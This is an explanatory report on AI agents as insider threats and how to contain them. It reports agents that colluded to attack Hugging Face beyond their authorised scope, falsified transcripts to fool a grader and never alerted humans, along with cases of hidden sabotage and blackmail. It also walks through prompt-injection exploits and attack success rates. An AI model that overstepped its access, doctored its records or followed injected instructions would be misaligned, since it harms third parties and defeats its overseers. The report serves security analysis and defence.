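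The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox and let it install software from an internal package service, but did not give the agents internet access or any way to contact one another. The instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, but the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved.

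Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for one another in the package service. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. They had already worked out the flags by a shortcut, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It judged that 97 were interested in the grader and that this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, and METR accepts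 that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one server and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

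The incident began with valid access and soon went beyond it. Agents needed only permission to install packages to leave a note in the package service. An agent that did so to ask for help with its task was overreaching at most. By the time hundreds of agents were trying to fool a grader, they had a goal OpenAI never gave them, which is misalignment. They were also exploiting security flaws and using other people's credentials, so much of the attack was not misuse of valid access.

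Many of the agents recognized that they were out of bounds. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, but it carried on. Some refused to take part. When one agent proposed e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Insider-threat programs rely on colleagues to report trouble, but here the colleagues were mostly copies of the same model, and over 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

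The agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection, but the message came from another agent under test, not an attacker.

Some agents altered OpenAI's records of their work. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined. All came from small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. The harness's detailed record of an agent's actions is reliable only if the agent cannot access the software that produces it.

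The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then improved its detection of this kind of behavior with hindsight. A warning is also only useful if it reaches the right people. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen.

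METR's account has limits. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it marks.

### Sound goals and unwanted routes

There is less evidence for overreach. Besides the misread instruction to delete e-mails, Anthropic gave two other examples in its reply to CAISI. In one, an agent without e-mail access finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a one-on-one calendar invitation. In the other, an agent barred from a company's HR system deduces employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

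The e-mail agent misunderstood a sentence, and could have prevented the loss by asking the user one question. The other two agents understood their tasks but missed the reason for a restriction. A company that closes its HR system to an agent probably wants to keep salaries private, but the permissions don't include that reason. The calendar case is less clear. Perhaps the company didn't want the agent contacting people, or perhaps nobody had connected its e-mail yet, in which case the user might be grateful for the workaround. Anthropic also says that whether a workaround is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see.

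The refund agent could get around its $200 limit in much the same way. If the retailer owes a customer $250, the agent might pay $150 and then another $100. The payment service accepts both, and the customer gets the right amount. But the manager set the limit so that a person would review large refunds, and nobody reviews this one. A cap on the total paid per order would prevent this, but someone would have to anticipate the problem.

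Anthropic offers its three examples as illustrations, without naming a company or a date. They make the mechanism clear but aren't evidence of how often agents do such things at work.

### Why nobody has a rate

The staged tests also cannot show how often misalignment occurs in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for failures and tailored many scenarios to the models they were testing, so a low figure for another model may mean only that they did not find the scenarios in which it fails. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) calls an agent with valid access and misaligned goals a "synthetic insider threat" and argues that it might behave well under evaluation and then misbehave in production.

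The public learns only about real incidents that someone notices and decides to disclose. Hugging Face published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement five days later. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, OpenAI alone would have decided how much to disclose. Even after OpenAI and METR published their findings in August, the headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed.

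The investigators also had reason to be tactful. METR acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the July behavior was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR says independent researchers would need to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents to find out.

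A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents completed without causing harm, and the published accounts don't provide one. Small cases of overreach are probably the most likely to go uncounted. For example, a retailer that finds complaints missing may blame a software fault or a clerk.

The retailer can still take some precautions without knowing the rate. Keeping deleted complaints for a month costs so little that it makes sense even if the agent will probably never empty the queue. Paying someone to approve every reply is harder to justify when nobody can say how many bad replies that would prevent.

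### Disloyal, careless or neither

Gemini's hidden sabotage comes closest to that of a disloyal insider. The agent had valid access, knew what the project lead wanted, worked against it and concealed what it had done. The blackmailing models of 2025 also acted like disloyal insiders, whatever the cause. An employer can respond much as it would to a dishonest employee, by checking the work itself instead of relying on the agent's report. In the sabotage scenario, measurements from the training run were nearly flat, which might have led a suspicious reviewer to ask why.

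The models that stopped a job and told the team are more like employees who disobey on principle. They still overrode a decision that was not theirs to make, but the project lead knew about it and could reverse it.

The agent that misread the e-mail instruction resembles a careless insider, and the deletion limits suggested for the refund agent would contain most of the damage.

The calendar and salary examples fit neither description. In both, the agent competently serves its user's goal. Telling it to be more careful would not help much, because it made no mistake, and looking for hidden motives would find nothing. The company would have to give the agent the reason for each restriction, or check for the result the restriction is meant to prevent, such as a document that lists salaries.

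The agents that attacked Hugging Face also fit neither kind of insider well. They were not careless, since many of them knew that the attack was out of scope. Disloyal employees usually expect to gain something, whereas some of these agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Hugging Face had also never given them access. OpenAI could have vetted and monitored them as insiders, but to Hugging Face they were outside intruders, just as MJ Rathbun was an outsider to the maintainer it attacked.

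## Agents tricked into misusing valid access

An agent with a sound goal and clear instructions can still do harm if a stranger's text steers it. Computer scientists knew about this kind of failure decades before language models. Their standard example is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recalled an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file there.

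Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file to write debugging output to. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it carried authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, which installed it. Its programmers meant it to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority each request to the operating system relied on. More generally, a program is a confused deputy when a less privileged party gets it to use its own authority on their behalf.

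The obvious fixes do not work well. Restricting the compiler to the customer's own directory would have stopped customers from sending output elsewhere, which they had good reasons to do. Blocking only the name of the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, along with any that Tymshare might add. Hardy points out that the output code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the extra permission. Tymshare then let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

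The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger who writes to the complaints mailbox has no right to read other customers' orders, but the agent does. When the agent follows the hidden line and looks up names and addresses, it uses its own token, so the order database has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler had permission to open any file in the directory for any reason. Security engineers call this ambient authority. Hardy did not use the term, but an online summary of *The Confused Deputy* applies it to his compiler. The refund agent also has ambient authority, because its token for the order database opens any order, whether the agent is helping the customer who placed the order or obeying someone else.

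Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who is not allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. Each request therefore includes the right to carry it out, and the operating system does not have to determine whose authority applies.

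Similarly, the retailer could use ordinary software to identify the customer behind each complaint and give the agent a token that opens only that customer's orders and allows replies only to the address on the account. The model might still follow the hidden line, but the lookup would fail.

Two gaps would remain. An agent handling a genuine complaint would still be allowed to issue a refund, so a line hidden in the complaint could persuade it to pay the sender $150 that the retailer does not owe. And a manager who asks for a summary of the month's complaints has to give the agent access to all of them. If one contains an injection, the agent will read it while it has that wider access.

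### How prompt injection works

Conventional systems can keep commands separate from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and security companies, gives two examples. A processor can mark part of its memory as data, never to be run as code. A database can accept a prepared statement, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and the user's text only fills in the blanks. If a user types a command into a blank, the database treats it as text.

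Language models have no equivalent of the prepared statement. The harness joins the retailer's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's e-mail into one sequence of text, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. The harness can put markers around the e-mail and add a warning to treat it as data, but the markers and the warning are just more text in the same sequence. Developers can train a model to tend to give the retailer's instructions more weight than the e-mail, but training doesn't enforce a rule as the prepared statement does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

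The retailer can't solve the problem by telling the agent to ignore every instruction in an e-mail. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that an agent has to let some outside text change its behavior, because it learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation. The refund agent regularly has to act on text from customers. If one writes "please refund the card I used, not my store credit", the agent should probably do it.

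Some injections also affect an agent's later work. In its reply to CAISI, Anthropic described attackers planting false information that an agent saves to its memory during routine work. An attacker might e-mail the refund agent a false claim that a certain address belongs to the retailer's auditor. If the e-mail passed any filter and the agent saved the claim, the agent could send that address a list of customers weeks later.

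### Where the agent differs from the compiler

Hardy's compiler treated the customer's text only as a file name, so the customer could redirect just one operation, though the trick would work every time. An agent interprets what it reads, so an attacker can ask in ordinary language for anything the agent's tools allow. But the agent may refuse, which the compiler could not do, and its response can change with the wording or from one run to the next.

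Hardy's remedy, capabilities, is also weaker for agents because they interpret what they read. The compiler's programmers decided in advance which capability to use for each output, but an agent that holds several capabilities chooses among them as it works, and a persuasive e-mail can influence the choice. Capabilities therefore help most when the agent never receives the ones an attacker wants. Relying on the model's judgment is riskier. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard that correctly denies unauthorized access 99 percent of the time leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit.

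### Flaws in working products

Researchers have found confused deputies in workplace products. EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's e-mail and files. The attacker only had to send the user an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the e-mail along with internal material, and the instructions led it to put private data into a web address that the user's software then loaded. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

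*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code file. When Claude Code read the file, it could collect secret keys from the programmer's machine and send them to the attacker through a network command. Anthropic required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but had exempted this one by mistake. As at Tymshare, a permission that seemed harmless became dangerous when an outsider could influence how the program used it.

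In early 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a similar attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Instructions hidden in an innocent-looking file led the agent to send private data out of its sandbox. It used an API on the sandbox's list of approved connections, so it did not need the user's explicit approval. The attack worked on several Claude models. A list of approved connections is a poor safeguard unless the system also checks what data goes through them. The refund agent has the same weakness, since its replies to customers are an approved way for data to leave the company.

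Researchers found these flaws by looking for them, so the cases show that such attacks are possible but don't show that criminals use them often. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that most attackers still made more money from phishing (deceptive messages to people) or ransomware. It expected that to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable data.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models worked as agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an e-mail or a web page. In most scenarios,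 an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not reveal this to the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an e-mail about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. Agents that called tools, as the refund agent does, were the easiest to attack, at 4.8 percent. The most successful technique was to insert text that imitated the model's reasoning, which suggests that attackers gain a lot from the single stream of text.

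These rates are probably too high for everyday conditions in one respect, because the attackers could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone writing to the retailer would have to guess. But the requirement to hide the action lowers the rates. In those scenarios, an attack that made an agent leak a customer list would not have counted as a success if the agent then admitted it, even though the list would already have leaked.

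Developers have since released models that do much better against known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, gives results for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions because they tended to work on several models. The attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1. The figure was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others.

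A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack the test scenarios. For web browsing, Anthropic used attacks that professional testers had developed against an earlier model. The table shows how often Fable 5.1 followed the injected instruction, first as the share of attempts that succeeded, then as the number of scenarios with at least one success.

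| Agent's work | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, newer version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios |
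| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%; 10 scenarios | 0%; no scenarios |

In the coding tests, the safeguards were programs that checked each tool call's results for signs of injection. The browsing test also used a second program that could block dangerous actions.

Both versions of Shade attacked the same 40 coding scenarios. The newer version raised the success rate against Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, from about 3 to 91 percent when the model could reason before answering. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, since a real attacker could not usually train on the target or try 200 times unnoticed.

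Fable 5.1's part in the coding failures is hard to judge because Anthropic's software passes requests that look like dangerous hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the newer Shade went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the software did not divide the requests at random, so Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those passed to Opus 4.8. A retailer that tests one model needs to know whether another will sometimes answer in its place.

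The safeguards around an agent can matter more than the choice of model. The news site VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent using Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them.

OpenAI's published results are harder to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.963 for robustness against known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injections from chat users better than attacks arriving through tools and outside content, the kind the refund agent faces. OpenAI says its later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

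### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt can still give an attacker a good chance of succeeding once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 200 attempts with p at 0.5 percent, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, this gives 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent.

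The refund agent reads 200 e-mails a day. If one in a hundred contains an injection, the agent faces 730 attacks a year. On Gray Swan's list of attacks, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. Even at that rate, the retailer would have about a 52 percent chance of at least one successful attack during the year.

Real attempts are often not independent, because the result of one can change the odds of the next. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The formula would put the chance of success within 200 attempts at almost 100 percent, but the measured figure was 78.6 percent. With safeguards, it was 57.1 percent.

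One likely reason is that an average hides differences between scenarios. Suppose an agent never fails in half of its scenarios and fails 1 percent of the time in the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5 percent. If every scenario had that rate, an attacker would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. The actual chance in a randomly chosen scenario is about 43 percent, because extra attempts achieve nothing in the safe half. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the chance of success. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

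A long run of failed attacks is reassuring but does not prove that an agent is safe. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed an e-mail assistant built on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. If the success rate were one in 2,000 and the attempts were independent, all 6,000 would still fail about 5 percent of the time. Willison thinks that developers' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against using agents where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. His view seems fair given these numbers. The retailer can usually correct a wrongly closed complaint, but it cannot undo the leak of a customer list.

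### The employee who falls for a phishing e-mail

The closest human equivalent to a manipulated agent is an employee who acts on a phishing e-mail. Both have valid access and no wish to harm the employer, so a check for disloyalty would not identify either of them. The employer should therefore limit what one deceived insider can do. If a clerk can open only the order they are handling, a fraudster who deceives them gets one address instead of thousands.

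It works less well for an attack on many copies of an agent at once, because the copies share the same weaknesses. Anthropic warns that an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it. In practice, some of those agents would probably resist, because copies of a model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, some failed the second time, even on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again.

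That is still a high rate for an attacker who can rehearse. Someone who knows which model the retailer uses could buy access to it and test hundreds of e-mails without the retailer noticing. If the retailer ran fifty refund agents and the best of those e-mails worked half the time, it would fool about 25 of them. The retailer's instructions and safeguards would probably lower that number, since the attacker would be rehearsing without them. A fraudster can also practice on people, but they won't be exact copies of the clerks he wants to fool.

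Using different models gives limited protection, because attacks that beat one model often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44 and 81 percent of them worked, depending on the model. One participant wrote a template that posed as the controls of a simulation. With small changes, it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

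People can also catch their mistakes afterwards in ways an agent may not be able to. A clerk who has sent a file to a fraudster may feel uneasy an hour later and call the security team. An injection can include an instruction to leave the action out of the agent's report, and the competition rewarded this kind of concealment. The harness may have recorded every step, but someone has to read the record to find the action, and they have little reason to look if the agent's summary mentions no problem.

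The similarity between copies also helps defenders. Once the retailer finds an e-mail that tricks the agents, it can add a filter or change the permissions for all fifty the same afternoon. Fifty clerks would each have to learn about the trick and remember it when the next message arrived.

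## Zero-trust architecture applied to agents

A filter that catches one malicious e-mail may miss the next, so the retailer also needs limits that still work after an e-mail has fooled an agent. Zero trust can supply some of these limits because the order and payment systems check every request against policy. These checks work well when an agent requests something outside its job, but much less well when it misuses access that the job requires.

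### Why a network location is not enough

Companies once protected their networks mainly at the edge, with a firewall that screened traffic from the internet. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's main publication on the subject, describes two problems with this approach. An intruder who gets past the firewall can move unhindered from one internal system to another, which security engineers call lateral movement. The edge is also hard to locate now that staff work from home and companies keep data on other firms' servers.

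Airports have the same weakness. Passengers pass through security once, and after that everyone in the boarding area is trusted. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing that needs protection, on the assumption that an attacker is already inside.

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets of zero trust. A company should treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect, and secure all communication, including traffic inside its own network. It should grant access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the fewest rights the task needs. Its access policy should reflect current conditions, such as the state of the requesting device and the account's recent behavior. It should also monitor the condition of its devices, authenticate and authorize every request before granting access, and use the data it collects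 to improve the policy.

Agents fit these tenets imperfectly. A session can contain many actions, and the evaluation used to approve it may have happened only "sometime recently". This works better for an accountant who opens forty files a day than for an agent that can make hundreds of tool calls in an hour.

The tenets also don't cover anonymous members of the public, because a company can't impose its internal policies on them. They also miss a stranger who hides an instruction in an e-mail the agent reads, because the policy checks only the agent that makes the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, not just as a flaw in how models handle text.

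### One refund, step by step

Three components handle each request. The policy engine decides whether to allow it. The policy administrator carries out that decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any token the session needs. The policy enforcement point stands in front of the resource and lets through only the connections that the administrator has set up. The three communicate on a separate channel, which the refund agent should not be able to reach.

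Suppose a customer emails that a $150 lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the email, finds the order and asks to issue a refund. Its harness sends the request to the enforcement point in front of the payment service, which accepts connections only from that point. The enforcement point checks the agent's credential and passes the request to the administrator, which forwards it to the engine.

The engine then consults several sources. The subject database lists the refund agent's account and its right to issue refunds. The asset database confirms that the server runs approved, up-to-date software. The payment service's requirements cap refunds at $200, and a feed of threat reports contains nothing about this server. The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The administrator creates a token for the session and tells the enforcement point to open the connection. The refund goes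 through, and the connection closes when the work is done, the session times out or a security alert arrives.

A company can require a request to meet every condition, or combine the conditions into a score and set a threshold for each resource. It can also choose whether the engine judges each request alone or considers the account's earlier activity. With any of these choices, the engine can establish that the right agent asked for a permitted refund from a healthy server, but none of its sources can confirm that the lamp was broken.

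### What changes for agents

The retailer would first have to give each running agent its own identity. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains identity standards, ranks shared credentials as the most pressing threat from agents today. Members of the group that wrote it had seen private equity firms run assistants on partners' accounts, and insurers run agents logged in as human claims adjusters. The logs in such firms can't show whether the person or the agent acted. If fifty refund agents shared one account, the retailer would struggle to find the one that leaked an address and could not shut it down without stopping the rest.

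Engineers already identify running programs using workload identity. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to programs, and its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about a program before issuing it an identity. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one option for agents. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that similarly gives each agent a certificate when it starts, and every service the agent contacts can identify it.

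The platform also keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's container, the sealed-off environment in which it runs, and gives them only to the container that needs them, usually the tool's. An injection can't make the model reveal a password it never received, but it can still make the model use that password through the tool.

A certificate identifies an agent's software but not the text influencing its behavior, so the refund agent's certificate stays the same when a hidden line changes what the agent does. The OpenID Foundation points out that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently under different instructions, and that existing identity frameworks cannot represent the difference.

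Short-lived credentials address theft. An OAuth token can specify which service will accept it, what its holder may do there and when it expires. Members of the OpenID group found agents in production using tokens that lasted four months, and the group recommends minutes for most work. It also wants agents to hold no standing privileges, so that each receives access when a task needs it and loses it afterwards. (Some proposed tokens also name both the agent and the person it acts for.)

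A five-minute token gives a thief who copies it little time to use it, but the time limit does little to stop a manipulated agent. If an e-mail fools the agent at ten o'clock and its token expires at five past, the retailer's system will issue another, because the agent still has the right identity and the same job. A token that gives access to only one customer's orders, in line with Hardy's remedy, would do more to limit the damage.

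Checking every tool call closes the gap that sessions leave. A common design puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite its own rules. The gateway checks whether the caller's role allows the tool, how often the caller has used it, and details of the call such as the recipient or web address.

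A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. In tests of two agent programs that still had built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The OpenID group found that some monitoring products don't inspect a connection after it switches from ordinary web requests to a continuous stream. Before relying on the gateway, the retailer would have to disable the built-in tools and check for other traffic that escapes inspection.

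Limits on outgoing connections restrict where a fooled agent can send data. The retailer could allow the refund agent to contact only the order database, the payment service, the mail server and the model's provider. But as with Claude Cowork, data could still leave through an approved connection, here the mail server. Such limits can also fail outright, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face.

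The last change is fast revocation. The OpenID group wants companies to be able to cancel one agent's identity immediately without disabling the employee's account or other agents. Services then need to check a list of canceled tokens or check with the issuer, because a service that only reads the expiry date will keep accepting a canceled token until that date. Even instant revocation may come too late, since a leak can take only seconds.

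### The argument from indistinguishable requests

All these checks can still let an attacker misuse an agent's legitimate access, a limit that Rose and colleagues partly foresaw in 2020. They warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into a task the attacker had no right to perform, though they were thinking of agents that help run the security system itself. They also acknowledged that a malicious insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach.

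Suppose a policy decides each request from only four inputs: the subject making it, the action, the resource and the context, such as the time and the state of the server. If a request that the retailer wants and one that an attacker caused agree on all four, the policy must give both the same answer, so it either allows the attack or blocks the legitimate work.

Randomizing the policy's decisions doesn't help. If the policy allows such requests with probability p, it wrongly allows the attacker's request with probability p and wrongly blocks the wanted one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

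For the refund agent, the first request might come on Monday, when a customer named Ben complains about a lamp and the agent looks up his order. The second might come on Tuesday, when a stranger's e-mail contains the hidden line about other recent customers and the agent looks up Ben's order again. Both times the same agent asks to read the same record from the same server, during office hours and at a normal pace. The order database has to allow both requests or refuse both, and if it refuses them, the agent can't handle complaints.

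With those inputs, the retailer can at best compare the expected benefit of allowing such lookups with the expected loss. Let q be the share of them that an attacker caused, v the value of a legitimate lookup and L the loss from a leak. Allowing the lookups is worthwhile when (1 − q)v is greater than qL. If one lookup in a hundred is an attack, the retailer should allow them unless the loss from a leak is more than 99 times the value of a legitimate lookup. A leaked home address could easily cause a loss that large, in which case the retailer should take away the access or find a better input.

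Two recent papers prove versions of this result. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) illustrates it with 64 invented pairs of cases in which an agent summarizes someone's contact details. Within each pair, the task, the retrieved text and the proposed reply match byte for byte, and only an outside rule about whether to share the details differs, so a classifier that never sees the rule must get one case in each pair wrong.

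*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) concludes that no fixed policy can block every attack made through an agent's context without also blocking some legitimate work. Its theorem applies where an agent can't verify a claim it has read, and so can't tell an attack from a legitimate request. The title claims more than the theorem proves. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show such cases will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can check.

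"Context" could include anything, even the reason for the request. The proof applies only to policies that lack the deciding fact, so it does not apply to a retailer that supplies that fact. However, the inputs that Rose and colleagues list for the policy engine describe accounts, devices, resources and threats, but not the instruction behind a request.

### Inputs that could tell the requests apart

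*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes checking whether the source of an instruction had the authority to give it and whether the action fits the task, instead of looking for suspicious words. The phrase "email the CEO", for example, may be harmless text in a message that a user wants summarized, or it may be an instruction that an attacker planted.

If the gateway can check which complaint the agent is assigned, it can distinguish the two lookups of Ben's order. On Monday the agent is working on Ben's complaint, but on Tuesday it is working on the stranger's, so the gateway can refuse Tuesday's lookup. A task can also limit quantity. In an example from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, and the agent reads an injected claim that guitars must always be bought in pairs. Buying a guitar fits the task, so a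 rule about permitted actions would allow the second purchase, while a rule that allows only one purchase would stop it.

The retailer can trust the record of a task only as much as its source. If a customer logs in to submit a complaint, ordinary software can reliably link it to an order. An e-mail is weaker evidence, because a sender can forge the address or quote somebody else's order number. If a model infers the task from the message, an attacker who writes the message can influence what the model infers. Broad tasks, such as the manager's monthly summary, also weaken the check, because they justify reading everyone's orders.

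*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) offers a way to measure what a task check contributes. It holds fixed a request that a model has already made and compares what happens under different policies at the resource. Any difference must then come from the policy, not from the model behaving differently on a second run. The retailer could test its own rules this way with requests from its logs.

The origin of the instruction is harder to establish. The harness knows where each piece of text came from, but nobody can reliably say which piece caused a request, because the model reads them as one stream. *Pincer* (2026) avoids the question by asking whether the system would have approved the request without the untrusted text. Let T be the trusted text, U the untrusted text and N text that the system has stripped of meaning. The rule, which the paper calls grant integrity, is:

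If D(T, N, U) = grant, then D(T, N, nothing) = grant.

To produce N, the system replaces untrusted text with random-looking codes. It can still use the codes to match a request with an earlier one, but an attacker can't use them to persuade the model of anything. For the refund agent, T would include the retailer's instruction to handle the open complaint. Nothing in that instruction calls for other customers' addresses, so the system would refuse Tuesday's lookup whatever the stranger wrote.

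The rule relies on the attacker having no control over the user and on the user making safe decisions. It also makes refunds harder, because the reason for a refund usually appears only in the customer's e-mail, which is untrusted. To refund a broken lamp, the retailer would need evidence from a source it trusts, such as a courier's damage report or a scan of the returned parcel. It would have to wait for that evidence or refuse some refunds it now pays promptly.

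The agent's earlier actions are the easiest input to obtain, provided the gateway records them on a machine the agent can't change. The gateway could then use that record to cap total refunds per order, so the agent couldn't split a large refund to avoid review.

Past activity is little help in detecting the first bad action, though. The lookup of Ben's order may be the only unusual thing the agent does all day, and a fraudulent $150 refund may be the first on its order. That refund also fits the assigned task. If the sender's lamp is in perfect condition and the hidden line tells the agent to treat it as broken, the retailer may have no record that distinguishes the case from an honest complaint. Human clerks face the same problem with customers who lie.

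### What researchers have built and tested

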